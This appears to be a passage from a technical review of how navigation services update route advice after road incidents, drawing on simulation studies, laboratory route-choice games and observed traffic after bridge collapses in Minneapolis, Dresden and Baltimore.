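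A service that can recognise an accident could instead prepare different advice for each situation. *Convergence in a Repeated Non-atomic Routing Game with Partial Signaling* (Zhu and Savla, 2022) analyses this idea on parallel roads. In each round, chance determines the state of the roads, such as whether there is an incident. Everyone knows the probabilities, but only the planner sees the actual state before recommending routes. A fixed fraction of drivers receive the recommendations, and they become less likely to follow them if past recommendations have, on average, made drivers lose time. The other drivers choose the best route given their forecast of what the first group will do.

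Zhu and Savla prove that the participating drivers' flows converge, with probability one, to the flows the planner recommends for each state. The recommendations must be "obedient", meaning that a driver who knows the probabilities has no reason to choose a different route. Once drivers trust the recommendations, which takes time, the service can switch to its accident plan within a single round, because it doesn't have to find the new equilibrium by trial and error.

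The model draws a new state independently in each round, but a real closure usually lasts for many rounds. A planner also can't prepare for every combination of closures on a large network. Ready-made plans are probably most useful for a few important roads, such as bridges and tunnels, with gradual updating everywhere else.

### Clearing a closed road

A closure is simpler than a slowdown in one respect, because every driver whose route uses the road has to leave it. Suppose the service sends full switches to a random share π of drivers in each round. After n rounds, a fraction (1 − π)ⁿ of the affected drivers still have the old route. Rerouting at least 99 percent of them takes 1 round if π = 1, 7 rounds if π = 0.5, and 44 rounds if π = 0.1.

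The practical effect depends on how often the service updates. The table also converts the earlier recovery times, the times needed to remove 90 percent of the error after a slowdown.

| Method | Rounds | Updates every 30 seconds | Every minute | Every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed road, π = 1 | 1 | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Closed road, π = 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 minutes | 7 minutes | 35 minutes |
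| Closed road, π = 0.1 | 44 | 22 minutes | 44 minutes | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| Slowdown, constant step that halves the error | 4 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Slowdown in round 150, steps of 1/n | 1,350 | 11 hours | 22.5 hours | 4.7 days |

A small update share keeps later swings small, but it reroutes drivers too slowly after a closure. At π = 0.1, an affected driver waits ten rounds on average for a new route. With updates every five minutes, many would reach the barrier before getting one. The times in the table also cover only sending out the advice, and a driver who has passed the last turning before the closure can't use it.

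### Updating affected drivers first

The service could set π = 1 for drivers whose routes use the closed road and keep π = 0.1 for everyone else. Moving all the affected drivers at once can't overshoot on the closed road, because the right number of cars there is zero.

Giving affected drivers priority matters even more under the sequential schedule, which updates one driver per round. If 50 of 100 drivers have routes on the closed road, updating those 50 first takes 50 rounds. If the service instead picks one of the 100 at random each round, the expected share of affected drivers without new advice takes 459 rounds to fall below 1 percent.

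The order in which affected drivers receive new routes can also matter. Satsukawa and colleagues describe a special class of networks with queues in which the service can assign drivers their best routes in order of departure time. Once a driver has a best route, nothing that later drivers do can make another route better, so one pass through the list reaches equilibrium in exactly one step per driver. After a closure, a computer could run this pass using the new road conditions before sending any advice. On ordinary networks, later drivers can delay earlier ones where their routes cross, so one pass may not be enough.

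### Restarting the steps after an incident

A service that uses shrinking steps could return to large ones when it detects an incident. With steps of 0.099/n on the two roads, a restart would remove the whole expected error in the first round. Without a restart, removing 90 percent of it would take 1,350 rounds. Steps of 1/n would be a bad choice because every restart would repeat the five oversized initial steps.

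Crippa and colleagues prove that suitably restarted low-regret rules can follow a game through repeated changes if the number of changes grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The guarantee is again an average one, and it concerns coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed choice. This is a looser standard than Nash equilibrium. They also show that a rule designed for too few changes can fail badly, with total error growing in proportion to time.

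To restart at the right moment, the service has to distinguish incidents from random variation. With 50/50 advice, the travel time on road A varies with a standard deviation of half a minute, so a sudden four-minute delay is obvious from one reading, but a one-minute delay could be chance. If the service updated every minute and restarted whenever A took at least one minute longer than expected, chance alone would trigger about 40 restarts a day. A two-minute threshold would reduce this to about one false alarm every 18 days. Across 10,000 such roads, that would still be more than 500 a day, so the service should restart only the advice for drivers near the suspected incident.

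A constant step avoids the detection problem. It adds some variation in calm conditions, though the increase was small on the two roads. The step must stay within the safe limit for the schedule, the level of demand and the age of the data. A service could also combine a moderate constant step for everyone with immediate updates for drivers whose road has closed.

### Limiting how many drivers go to one detour

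Clearing a road quickly can overload whichever road replaces it. Suppose three identical roads, A, B and C, each carry 50 cars and take 15 minutes. Road A closes, and B looks slightly quicker than C. If the service sends all 50 displaced drivers to B, trips there take 20 minutes while C still takes 15. Sending 25 to each road would be best, since both would then take 17.5 minutes.

The service can get close to this without knowing how steeply travel times rise. If it sends at most ten cars to each detour per round, 20 drivers leave A in each of the first two rounds and the last ten leave in the third. Even if those ten all go to B, the detours carry 80 and 70 cars, and their travel times differ by one minute instead of five, but clearing A takes three rounds instead of one.

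Another method is to add a penalty to a detour's travel time when too many drivers use it. *Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information* studies penalties that rise while use exceeds a limit and fall when it drops below. The 2025 paper finds that if the penalties change slowly enough and the limits can all be met at once, the combined process still converges and the excess eventually disappears. But slow penalties wouldn't prevent the initial surge, as a fixed limit on each round's diversions would. With a limit of 75 cars on B and a penalty that rises by 0.02 minutes per excess car, 100 cars would add only half a minute to B's penalty in the first round.

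## How did the two schedules respond to a simulated accident?

Yang and colleagues tested the parallel and random schedules by slowing down roads partway through a simulation and letting the service adjust its advice. Both schedules ended with almost the same travel times, but the random one took longer to settle. (Apart from results credited to named papers, the calculations below are original analysis.)

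### The two test networks

The smaller network has nine intersections and 60 users. Thirty of them travel from intersection 1 to 7, twenty from 3 to 9, and ten from 1 to 9, with three or four routes for each trip. Another 50 drivers don't use the service and choose routes at random, but favour quicker ones. Travel times rise linearly with traffic (ζ = 1, η = 0.35), and every road has a capacity of 60. In round 150, an accident slows the road from 5 to 6.

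The larger network has the road layout of Sioux Falls, and its 100 users share the roads with 200 other drivers. Sixty users travel from node 1 to node 10, 25 from node 2 to node 18, and 15 from node 4 to node 16. Travel times follow the usual formula for road traffic, and every road has a capacity of 100. The road from node 6 to node 8 slows in round 100, and the road from node 10 to node 16 slows in round 200.

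Yang and colleagues compared the parallel schedule and the random one (π = 0.5) with four simpler kinds of advice. One sends everyone on the shortest path, and another picks a path at random. A third aims for equilibrium but ignores drivers who don't use the service. The fourth also aims for equilibrium and accounts for those drivers, but it never changes during the trip. The table gives the users' total travel time in the paper's units.

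| Advice | Small network, steady | Small network, after accident | Sioux Falls, steady | Sioux Falls, after both slowdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path for everyone | 2,264.8 | 2,508.5 | 3,356.4 | 4,265.2 |
| Random path | 2,076.7 | 2,192.2 | 3,033.0 | 3,718.1 |
| Equilibrium, ignoring other drivers | 2,117.6 | 2,150.9 | 3,300.3 | 2,762.3 |
| Equilibrium, never updated | 2,022.5 | 2,104.8 | 2,571.7 | 2,799.7 |
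| Equilibrium, parallel updates | 2,022.5 | 2,100.9 | 2,571.7 | 2,759.0 |
| Equilibrium, random updates | 2,022.5 | 2,100.9 | 2,571.7 | 2,759.2 |

### How much updating helped

Parallel updating saved 3.9 units (0.2 percent) on the small network and 40.7 units (1.5 percent) on Sioux Falls, compared with equilibrium advice that never changed. Coordinating the initial advice saved far more. After the disruptions, the unchanged equilibrium advice still beat shortest-path advice by 403.7 units (16 percent) on the small network and 1,465.5 units (34 percent) on Sioux Falls.

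The shortest-path users apparently kept their original routes too. On the small network, all 60 of them used road 5–6, and after the accident every trip took 4.06 units longer, as it would if nobody changed route. So the experiments don't include a service that keeps redirecting everyone to whichever route is currently quickest, which is the kind of advice most likely to make traffic oscillate.

With fixed equilibrium advice, the accident on the small network added 82.3 units to total travel time, and updating the advice eliminated 5 percent of that increase. On Sioux Falls, the two slowdowns added 228 units, and updating eliminated 18 percent. No advice could eliminate the whole increase, because the roads themselves were slower. Updating is also designed to reach a new equilibrium rather than to minimize total travel time.

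### How bad the accident was

Yang and colleagues don't state the size of the accident, but we can estimate it from their results. The accident delayed each user on road 5–6 by 4.06 units when all 60 users took that road, and by 3.65 units when users chose paths at random and about 32 took it, so the delay grew with traffic. Both delays fit the travel-time formula if the accident raised the road's free-flow time by about 2.5 units and about 47 of the other drivers were using the road throughout.

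Based on the same numbers, only about 23 of the 60 users were on road 5–6 under equilibrium advice. They included all ten users going from 1 to 9, about a third of those going from 1 to 7, and one in seven of those going from 3 to 9. Each of the 23 lost about 3.5 units, roughly a tenth of a typical trip.

Updating gained so little partly because the accident was fairly mild and the original advice had already kept most users off the affected road. A full closure would be a much harder test for fixed advice, which would keep sending users to a blocked road.

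### Who gained and who lost

The small overall gain hides larger differences between groups. The table gives average travel times after the disruptions.

| Trip | Users | Never updated | Parallel updates | Change per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 1 to 7 | 30 | 33.79 | 34.07 | +0.28 |
| Small network, 3 to 9 | 20 | 35.92 | 36.25 | +0.33 |
| Small network, 1 to 9 | 10 | 37.28 | 35.38 | −1.90 |
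| Sioux Falls, 1 to 10 | 60 | 27.45 | 26.57 | −0.88 |
| Sioux Falls, 2 to 18 | 25 | 29.15 | 29.76 | +0.61 |
| Sioux Falls, 4 to 16 | 15 | 28.25 | 28.05 | −0.20 |

On the small network, 50 of the 60 users did slightly worse with updating. They lost a total of 15 units, while the other ten, who were going from 1 to 9, gained 19. Yang and colleagues call this the "paradox of route update". The accident affected these ten users most, and when they moved to other routes, they slowed down the users there. For example, every route from 1 to 9 that avoids road 5–6 uses road 8–9, which is also on two of the three routes from 3 to 9.

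Updating the advice spread the delay more evenly. With fixed advice, the accident delayed each user going from 1 to 9 by 3.52 units, each user going from 1 to 7 by 1.24 and each user going from 3 to 9 by 0.50. With updating, the delays were 1.62, 1.52 and 0.83 units, respectively.

Yang and colleagues argue that the paradox is unlikely in practice because the ten users would abandon the old advice if they knew about the accident, and the other groups could not then keep their shorter trips. This is reasonable if drivers can learn about the accident from another source, but those who rely entirely on the service might well stay on the slow road.

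On Sioux Falls, the users who ended up worse off were those going from 2 to 18. Both of their routes include road 6–8, so updates could not route them around it. Users going from 1 to 10 had a route that avoided road 6–8. With updating, their trips became slightly shorter than before the slowdowns, at 26.57 units instead of 26.86. This may be because all their routes end on road 9–10. When road 10–16 slowed, drivers going on to 16 or 18 had a reason to avoid both 9–10 and 10–16, which would have left road 9–10 emptier.

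### Fresh advice based on wrong traffic figures

The oddest result on Sioux Falls was that the total for the advice that ignored other drivers fell from 3,300.3 units in steady traffic to 2,762.3 after two roads slowed. Slower roads can't shorten trips if everyone keeps the same route, so the service almost certainly revised this advice after the slowdowns. In steady traffic, the service had underestimated congestion and probably sent too many users along road 6–8. The slowdown there would then have moved them to routes they should already have been using.

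This misinformed but apparently updated advice came within 0.1 percent of the best total on the Sioux Falls network, where it was 1.3 percent better than accurate advice that never changed. On the small network, it was 2.2 percent worse than the unchanging advice. The experiments therefore don't settle whether a service benefits more from fresh advice or from counting everyone on the road.

Some users can also benefit from the service's mistakes. In steady traffic on Sioux Falls, trips from 4 to 16 took 22.39 units when the service ignored other drivers and 22.64 when it accounted for them. Yang and colleagues call this the "paradox of misinformation" and again doubt the benefit would last, because users on the other trips would stop following the poor advice.

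### Is parallel updating more effective?

Yang and colleagues conclude that parallel updating is more effective because random updating takes more rounds to settle. Travel times are almost the same under both schedules, so they are no reason to prefer either one. On the small network, they are identical to two decimal places for every trip. On Sioux Falls, the totals differ by 0.2 units out of 2,759, because trips from 4 to 16 took 28.06 units under one schedule and 28.05 under the other.

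We would expect this if both schedules approach the same equilibrium and the totals describe traffic after it has settled. If the totals included the recovery period, the slower schedule should have done noticeably worse, so the published totals seem to leave out the only period in which the schedules could differ much.

The evidence on how quickly the advice settled comes from graphs of the advice over time. Yang and colleagues don't say how many rounds each schedule needed after the accident on the small network. On Sioux Falls, they report that the advice settled after about 20 rounds with parallel updates in steady traffic. With random updates, they note that the advice was stable after round 300, which is 100 rounds after the second slowdown, but they give no comparable figure for parallel updates.

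As on the two identical roads, the random schedule may have been slower only because it updates half as many users per round. For those roads, the table shows the average amount of updating each schedule needs to remove 90 percent of the error after the accident in the earlier example, which adds four minutes to road A.

| Schedule | Step size α | Rounds | Individual updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.05 | 4 | 400 |
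| Random, π = 0.5 | 0.05 | 8 | about 400 |
| Random, π = 0.5 | 0.10 | 4 | about 200 |

With the larger step, random updating is as fast as parallel updating and needs about half as many individual updates. Yang and colleagues don't state their step sizes. If they used the same step size for both schedules, their graphs mostly show the effect of updating fewer people.

The slower recovery also added little travel time in these experiments. If total travel time moved steadily from its level without updated advice to its level with it, each round of unfinished recovery added at most 0.2 percent on the small network and 1.5 percent on Sioux Falls. The effect was larger for the ten users going from 1 to 9, whose trips could be about 5 percent longer while they waited for better advice.

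The paper's abstract also states that parallel updating improves user compliance. But the simulated users always follow the advice, so the experiments can't show whether either schedule makes people more likely to follow it.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

One fair comparison would have both schedules shift the same amount of traffic per round on average. Another would give each schedule its own best step size. On the two roads, both schedules would then recover equally fast on average.

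A comparison of the two schedules should use the same accident, demand and traffic data for both, and add up everyone's travel time from the accident until traffic settles. The random schedule also needs many runs, because its results depend on which users get updates. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs and test only one update share, π = 0.5, so their results don't show how much the recovery varies between runs or whether that share is a good choice.

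A fair test would also include delays. In Yang and colleagues' model, traffic responds to new advice immediately, and every user can choose a whole new route in every round. These assumptions probably favour the parallel schedule, because large simultaneous changes are riskier when they are based on old data.

In September 2025, Yang's publication list included the paper only among the preprints. A follow-up, *Preference-Centric Route Recommendation* (Yang, Pan and Zhu, 2025), uses a similar small network with the same three trips but does not repeat the accident test. Its service offers each user two routes, observes which one the user picks and updates everyone's advice in parallel. Simulations with 10, 100 and 1,000 users agreed with the theoretical limit on how far users' choices fall short of the best available. That limit shrinks so slowly that cutting the average shortfall to a tenth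 can take 1,000 times as many rounds.

### Other simulations of rerouting after incidents

More recent incident simulations follow individual vehicles through traffic, so queues take time to form and clear. In *A Collision-Aware Predictive Rerouting Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Kinchen, Bai and Malikopoulos (2026) used the traffic simulator SUMO to stage collisions and bus stoppages on three city networks. They guided 5 to 50 percent of the vehicles, ran each case with three random seeds and compared nine set-ups, including one without rerouting.

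The paper's own method considers new routes every second and can reroute the same vehicle again after four seconds, up to three times. It accepts only detours that are at most 12 percent longer and meet an emissions limit. Three of the methods it is compared with make a vehicle wait 60 seconds between changes, allow six changes and normally require a 20 percent improvement. Another uses SUMO's built-in rerouting every ten seconds.

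| Method | Average trip (s) | Route changes per 100 trips | Time saved per route change (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rerouting | 231.9 | 0 | – |
| Kinchen and colleagues' full method | 231.8 | 1.4 | 7 |
| SUMO's built-in rerouting | 230.7 | 3.1 | 39 |
| Best of a few short routes | 230.5 | 3.0 | 46 |

The last column is the average time saved across all trips divided by the number of route changes per trip. Kinchen and colleagues say the main advantage of their method is that it changes routes less often, because frequent rerouting can be uncomfortable for passengers and make routes unstable. But each change also saved much less time than under the other methods. All the average trip times are within 0.6 percent of one another, so even the most active rerouting made little difference overall.

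These results show that checking routes every second need not produce many route changes if the conditions for accepting a detour are strict. They don't establish which refresh interval is best, because the methods also differ in their acceptance rules and the information they use. The paper's breakdown by share of guided vehicles and its overall averages can't both be true of the same set of trips. In the breakdown, the full method is 0.5 to 1.1 percent faster than the average of four rivals at every share, but in the overall averages it is about 0.5 percent slower.

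The full method uses a neural network to forecast congestion, but the forecasts may not have helped much. Assuming that current conditions would continue was more accurate than the network at 5 and 10 seconds ahead. The controller also had the time and location of each staged incident in advance, which no real service would have.

*Predictive Rerouting of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kinchen, Bai and Malikopoulos, 2026), a related study by the same team, found a larger benefit. It simulated disruptions on a New York network while guiding 5 to 45 percent of vehicles. Across five runs with 558 to 589 trips each, the team's method made 41 route changes, compared with 146 and 153 for two other methods. Its travel-time index, which compares the time spent on each road with the time a vehicle would need there with no other traffic, was about 1.8 percent lower than without rerouting.

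That index may overstate the benefit because it counts a road only if the same vehicle also used it on its original route in an undisrupted reference run. The average therefore leaves out most roads on a detour and any congestion on them. Total distance and emissions were lower without rerouting. Each case was run only once, so chance could account for some of the difference.

*Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) comes closer to testing the update share, although it studies air pollution in ordinary traffic. It reroutes 0, 5, 10 or 15 percent of vehicles every six minutes in the village of Schattdorf. Nitrogen dioxide near homes fell when the share rose from 0 to 5 percent, but higher shares made little further difference. By then, most vehicles with a faster route had already switched. This was a single run in a village with several parallel routes, so the useful share could be quite different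 elsewhere.

Another SUMO study, *GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing* (2026), varies the share of rerouted vehicles from 0 to 50 percent and refreshes their routes every 30 seconds. It limits the share so that frequent updates don't replace the initial routes being evaluated. In an accident test, however, if few vehicles can reroute, the result depends heavily on how well the original advice happened to avoid the accident, as it did on Yang and colleagues' small network.

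Drivers also have to find out that something has happened. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) notes that they may learn of an incident at different times, from a radio bulletin, a roadside sign, an app or the queue in front of them, and that ignoring these differences can lead to misleading conclusions. A bulletin that reaches many drivers at once resembles a parallel update, while a roadside sign informs drivers one after another as they pass. How realistic the random schedule is depends on how long a round lasts, which Yang and colleagues don't specify.

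## What has been observed among real drivers?

Unlike Yang and colleagues' simulated users, real drivers decide for themselves whether to follow advice. Researchers have recorded drivers' choices in laboratory games and after bridge collapses. In both settings a round usually stands for one day's trip, whereas a navigation service can update its advice many times during a single trip. (Apart from results credited to named papers, the calculations below are original analysis.)

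### Choosing between two roads in the laboratory

*Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) reports a two-road experiment with 12 groups of 18 people, mostly law and economics students in Bonn. Each person chose between a main road and a side road in 200 rounds and earned more money for shorter trips. The main road took 6 + 2 × (people on the road) units of time, and the side road took 12 + 3 × (people on the road). At equilibrium, 12 people take the main road, 6 take the side road, and every trip takes 30 units.

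After each round, half the groups learned only their own travel time, while the other half also learned the time on the road they hadn't taken. The table compares their results with a fixed 12/6 split and a mixed equilibrium, in which everyone picks the main road with probability 0.68 in every round.

| | Own time only | Both roads' times | Fixed 12/6 split | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
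| Average number on side road | 5.98 | 6.06 | 6 | 5.72 |
| Standard deviation between rounds | 1.78 | 1.67 | 0 | 1.98 |
| People changing roads per round | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Average travel time | 30.9 | 30.8 | 30 | 31.2 |

Traffic averaged out almost exactly to equilibrium, but it kept fluctuating until the end of every session. About a quarter of the participants changed roads in a typical round. The chaotic traffic in Chotibut and colleagues' model also averages out to equilibrium.

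The fluctuations added only about 3 percent to the average travel time. If everyone had chosen whichever road was quicker in the previous round, all 18 would have switched back and forth between the two roads together, and the average trip would have taken 54 units.

People avoided this partly because they didn't all react the same way. Selten and colleagues classed 44 percent of them as direct responders, who tended to change roads after a slow trip. Another 14 percent were contrary responders, who tended to leave a road after a quick trip, as if they expected others to crowd onto it. The rest showed no strong tendency. Opposite reactions partly cancel out, whereas nearly all the language-model copies in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment switched together.

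Seeing both roads' times made the fluctuations slightly smaller, whereas the same kind of information made Ezaki and colleagues' simple simulated learners swing much more. Selten and colleagues suggest that people who saw only their own time sometimes changed roads just to find out about the other one. In all six groups that saw both times, road changes became less frequent over the session, so these groups might have come closer to settling if they had played longer.

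In every group, people who changed roads more often tended to earn less. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the last round's travel times predicted the next round's poorly. With only 18 people, each choice adds two or three units to other people's trips, so chance matters more than it would on a busy road.

### The I-35W bridge collapse

The I-35W bridge over the Mississippi in Minneapolis carried about 140,000 vehicles a day until it collapsed on 1 August 2007. Zhu and Levinson (2010), in *Traffic Flow and Road User Impacts of the Collapse of the I-35W*, used freeway detectors to count the morning traffic entering five areas of increasing size around the bridge. They treated traffic as stable once it varied by less than five percentage points from week to week.

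| Approximate radius of area | Drop in traffic a week after the collapse | When traffic stabilised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 miles | 67% | about 24 August, over 40% below its old level |
| 2.5 miles | 25% | 28 September |
| 5.5 miles | 6.5% | 24 August |
| 8.5 and 15 miles | none notable | at once |

The time to settle therefore ranged from zero to eight weeks, depending on the area. Zhu and Levinson's overall figure for traffic near the bridge is about six weeks. *Asymptotic Approximations of Transient Behaviour for Day-to-Day Traffic Models* (Watling and Hazelton, 2018) describes one analysis behind that figure, which measured week-to-week changes in flow at 24 locations. From six weeks after the collapse, the size of these changes did not differ significantly from that in the same months of the previous year. This suggests that flows were no longer changing faster than usual, but not necessarily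 that drivers had found the quickest routes.

Six weeks is about 30 working days. If drivers removed 90 percent of the error in that time, correcting the same share of the remaining error each day, they corrected about 7 percent a day. In the earlier two-road example, the service with a constant step corrected about half the error in each round.

Traffic also overshot at first, as drivers avoided the area around the bridge even though the roads there had spare capacity. Zhu and Levinson suspect that a sense of risk kept them away. Drivers came back over the following weeks, without the endless swings of the parallel schedule.

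*Modeling the traffic flow evolution process after a network disruption* (He, 2010) gives a different account of the same collapse. After an unexpected change, past trips are a poor guide, so drivers first predict traffic and then correct their predictions as they gain experience. If many drivers predict a jam and stay away, the jam doesn't form, much as the warned copies in Ezaki and colleagues' study left one road almost empty. The model, which He calibrated and tested with field data from Minneapolis, approaches Wardrop equilibrium under mild assumptions.

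The day after the collapse, Minnesota's transport department turned a nearby road into a freeway to serve as a detour, and also added a lane to the I-94 bridge. The six weeks therefore reflect changes to the roads as well as drivers' learning.

Some of the displaced traffic seems to have disappeared. The I-94 bridge gained about 41,000 vehicles a day and seven city bridges gained 45,000 between them, but total counted crossings of the river fell by 46,000. That total leaves out three bridges that carried about 46,000 vehicles a day before the collapse but have no counts from after it, and some of the missing drivers may have used them. Models with a fixed number of drivers can't represent trips that people cancel or make somewhere else.

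### When drivers know in advance

Traffic seems to settle faster after a change that drivers expect. In May 2007, Minnesota's transport department closed two miles of Trunk Highway 36 for construction. It had warned the public and suggested detours in the preceding months. Zhu and Levinson found a drop in traffic beside the closure, but no shock or gradual recovery in the wider area. When the replacement I-35W bridge opened in September 2008, flows at 34 nearby detector stations stabilised within a week.

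By contrast, when a fire brought down part of an interchange near Oakland, California, in April 2007, traffic dipped and then gradually recovered. The pattern resembled the one in Minneapolis but was less pronounced.

A warning gives drivers time to plan new routes. But these events also differed in other ways. Highway 36 was a suburban road with a freeway nearby, and opening a bridge doesn't force anyone to change route.

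In York, England, researchers used licence plates to track how drivers responded when planned works closed one lane of a two-lane road. Clegg, in *It'll be alright by Friday*, fitted a model in which traffic changes at first and then returns to normal at a steady rate. The title comes from engineers' rule of thumb that a change which looks disastrous on Monday will be fine by the end of the week. Watling and Hazelton also describe route choice near roadworks in York as settling extremely quickly.

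In *Network impacts of a road capacity reduction*, Watling, Milne and Clark compared the routes drivers took in York with the predictions of an equilibrium model. Once fitted to traffic before the capacity reduction, the model broadly predicted how drivers would change their routes. It did poorly with other assumptions about how drivers weigh distance against time. Equilibrium can therefore be a good guide to where traffic ends up, but only if the planner knows how drivers weigh the two.

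Zhu and Levinson (2008), in *Planned and Unplanned Disruptions to Transportation Networks*, reviewed 16 studies of disruptions and reported settling times from several days in York to a year in Calgary, where a bridge had closed. The Calgary figure is doubtful because the researchers counted traffic on only two days, a year apart, which can't show when it settled. Zhu and Levinson's 2010 report cites the same study as finding that traffic reached equilibrium quickly.

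### Why drivers may not go back

The new I-35W bridge carried about 120,000 vehicles a day, compared with 140,000 on the old one. Eight months after it opened, its morning traffic was still 14 percent lower than two years earlier, a larger fall than on the network as a whole.

Guo and Liu (2011), in *Bounded Rationality and Irreversible Network Change*, explain this by assuming that drivers change routes only if they would save more than some threshold. Traffic can then settle into many different splits between routes, depending on where it started. Their model of the Minneapolis–St Paul network reproduced the incomplete return reasonably well. Zhu and Levinson suggest that familiarity with the new routes and memories of the tragedy also kept some drivers away.

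For example, suppose drivers on the two identical roads from earlier switch only if the other road is more than a minute quicker. Traffic starts at 50/50, then road A closes and all 100 drivers use B. When A reopens, drivers move back one at a time until 45 are on A and 55 are on B. The trip then takes 14.5 minutes on A and 15.5 on B, so nobody else switches and A permanently loses a tenth of its original traffic.

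The same reluctance can prevent small swings. When the split is 55/45 or closer, no one moves, even if the service updates everyone at once. But at 60/40, road B is two minutes quicker, so all 60 drivers on A switch at once and the usual swings begin. This threshold keeps traffic steady if it is already close to balance, but not if an accident has just disrupted it.

### The bridge collapses of 2024

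The Carola Bridge in Dresden, which carried 30,000 to 32,000 vehicles a day, collapsed early on 11 September 2024. In *How did the Urban Network Flow Adapt to the Collapse*, Ijaradar, Xie and colleagues (2026) used detector data from the three weeks before and after the collapse to find out where the bridge's traffic went.

| Where the traffic went | Vehicles per day |
|---|---|
| Albert Bridge | about 14,200 |
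| Marien Bridge | about 6,100 |
| Waldschlößchen Bridge | about 2,100 |
| Flügelweg Bridge | about 1,600 |
| Not found on any monitored bridge | about 8,000 |

Some of the missing drivers probably switched to public transport, since use of one park-and-ride site rose by 188 percent. Others may have worked from home or taken roads without detectors.

The Marien Bridge gained less than half as much traffic as the Albert Bridge, yet its busy periods lengthened more. On the Marien Bridge and the roads leading to it, afternoon peaks lasted up to 250 minutes longer. Ijaradar and colleagues explain that the bridge was already at or near capacity. The usual road formula also predicts that extra cars cause long delays at that point. This is a reason not to divide displaced traffic equally among the detours.

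Ijaradar and colleagues compared typical days before and after the collapse, but didn't measure how long traffic took to settle. They removed days with unusual traffic from both periods, which makes the comparison cleaner but may also have excluded some days when drivers were still adjusting.

A container ship brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge on 26 March 2024. Gong, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the collapse affected about 34,000 daily commuters, who had to make long detours through two harbour tunnels. In May, FMCSA (2024), the US regulator of trucks and buses, reported that traffic on the diversion routes had improved in recent weeks but remained worse than before the collapse. Traffic therefore seems to have still been changing almost eight weeks after the collapse.

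Traffic can settle after a disruption and still be slower than before. Maryland Reporter's *Baltimore metropolitan area traffic remains affected by the Key Bridge collapse* cites a regional planning body's finding that congestion on some major corridors rose by at least 25 percent. With one crossing gone, even a perfect equilibrium would be slower than the old one, so recovery shouldn't be judged by whether travel times return to their old levels.

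### Learning between trips and rerouting during them

All these studies count vehicles by the hour or the day. They show how traffic changed from one day to the next, but not whether individual drivers planned a new route at home or turned off when they saw a queue. Watling and Hazelton distinguish models like their own, in which drivers learn from trip to trip, from models in which drivers adapt at each junction during a trip.

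The distinction affects what we can learn about a navigation service from the six weeks in Minneapolis. A commuter who learns from experience gets one morning round per workday, so 30 rounds take six weeks, whereas an app that updates every minute gets through them in half an hour. But drivers don't complete 30 trips in that time, so the app starts each round before it can measure the full effect of the previous one.

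Few drivers had live navigation on their phones in 2007, while many did in 2024. Comparing Minneapolis in 2007 with Dresden and Baltimore in 2024 can't show the effect of live navigation on its own, because the cities had very different alternatives to the lost bridge. The Dresden counts also don't distinguish drivers who use navigation apps from those who don't.

### What live navigation services reveal

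Some of the most direct evidence from commercial services comes from attacks on them. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers used fake GPS traces to create fake traffic jams in Waze. Another team showed that fake users could manipulate Google Maps similarly. A third estimated that if 3 percent of users were fake, average travel time could rise by about 20 percent.

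These attacks show that false information can enter a service many drivers rely on, but not how often a service's ordinary advice creates a flash crowd.

None of the laboratory, closure or attack studies described here isolates the effect of the update schedule. They don't report how often Google Maps, Apple Maps or Waze recalculates a driver's route, how many drivers get new advice together, or whether the service coordinates routes between users. They also include no measurements of how often drivers follow a commercial app's advice, or of how congestion on real roads changes with the share of drivers who use one. The companies may have published some of this elsewhere.

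A useful field trial would randomly assign different update shares to comparable areas or days and record all drivers' travel times, including those of drivers without the app. It would also need to record who followed the advice. Otherwise, a schedule might appear to prevent swings only because drivers ignored the advice.

### Trust in route guidance

Whether drivers follow route advice probably depends on how accurate it has been. Ka and Ukkusuri simulated this on the road networks of Sioux Falls and Anaheim. Each simulated driver updates their estimate of a route's travel time every day, weighting the previous estimate 70 percent and new information 30 percent. The new information combines the times drivers experienced with the times the guidance gave, and drivers who trust the guidance more give it more weight.

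Trust falls when the guidance is off by more than six minutes on average and rises when it is off by less. One inaccurate day counts as much as five accurate ones, and older days gradually count less. If the guidance were inaccurate on one day in ten, trust would average about 64 percent in the long run. Ka and Ukkusuri chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real drivers.

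They then had the service understate travel times for 50 days on every route that included any of ten important roads. The table shows how much total travel time rose in Sioux Falls.

| Understatement | Increase if trust stays fixed | Increase if trust responds to errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| 70% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 65.3% | 5.6% |

When drivers can lose trust, a moderate error does more damage than a large one. An understatement of 30 percent produced an average error of less than three minutes on the first day, so drivers kept following the advice. With larger errors, they went back to relying on their own experience. This protection took time, and with the largest error, travel time peaked at 54 percent above normal before trust collapsed. The pattern was the same in Anaheim with an error of 70 percent, where travel time rose 14.5 percent under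 fixed trust and 2.2 percent when trust could fall.

The simulation also suggests that the share of drivers who rely on guidance matters. With a 70 percent understatement and fixed trust, raising the share of highly reliant connected vehicles from zero to 100 percent increased the extra travel time from 29.0 to 66.5 percent. When trust could fall, the same change raised it only from 2.5 to 5.3 percent. These figures describe false advice, so they don't show that accurate advice becomes more harmful as more people use it.

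We can apply the six-minute tolerance to the earlier swings between two identical roads if the service announces the times from the last round. Under the parallel schedule, everyone takes a road listed at 10 minutes and spends 20 minutes on it. That 10-minute error exceeds the tolerance, so trust would fall. Under the random schedule with π = 0.5, the announced times are off by only 3.3 minutes, so drivers would keep trusting advice that never settles. Distrust might weaken the larger swings if drivers went back to their usual routes, but Ka and Ukkusuri didn't test this.

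Trust can also take much longer to recover than traffic. In Sioux Falls, total travel time returned to normal as soon as the largest error ended, but trust took about 77 days. If a real accident happened during that time, drivers would still be inclined to ignore accurate advice.
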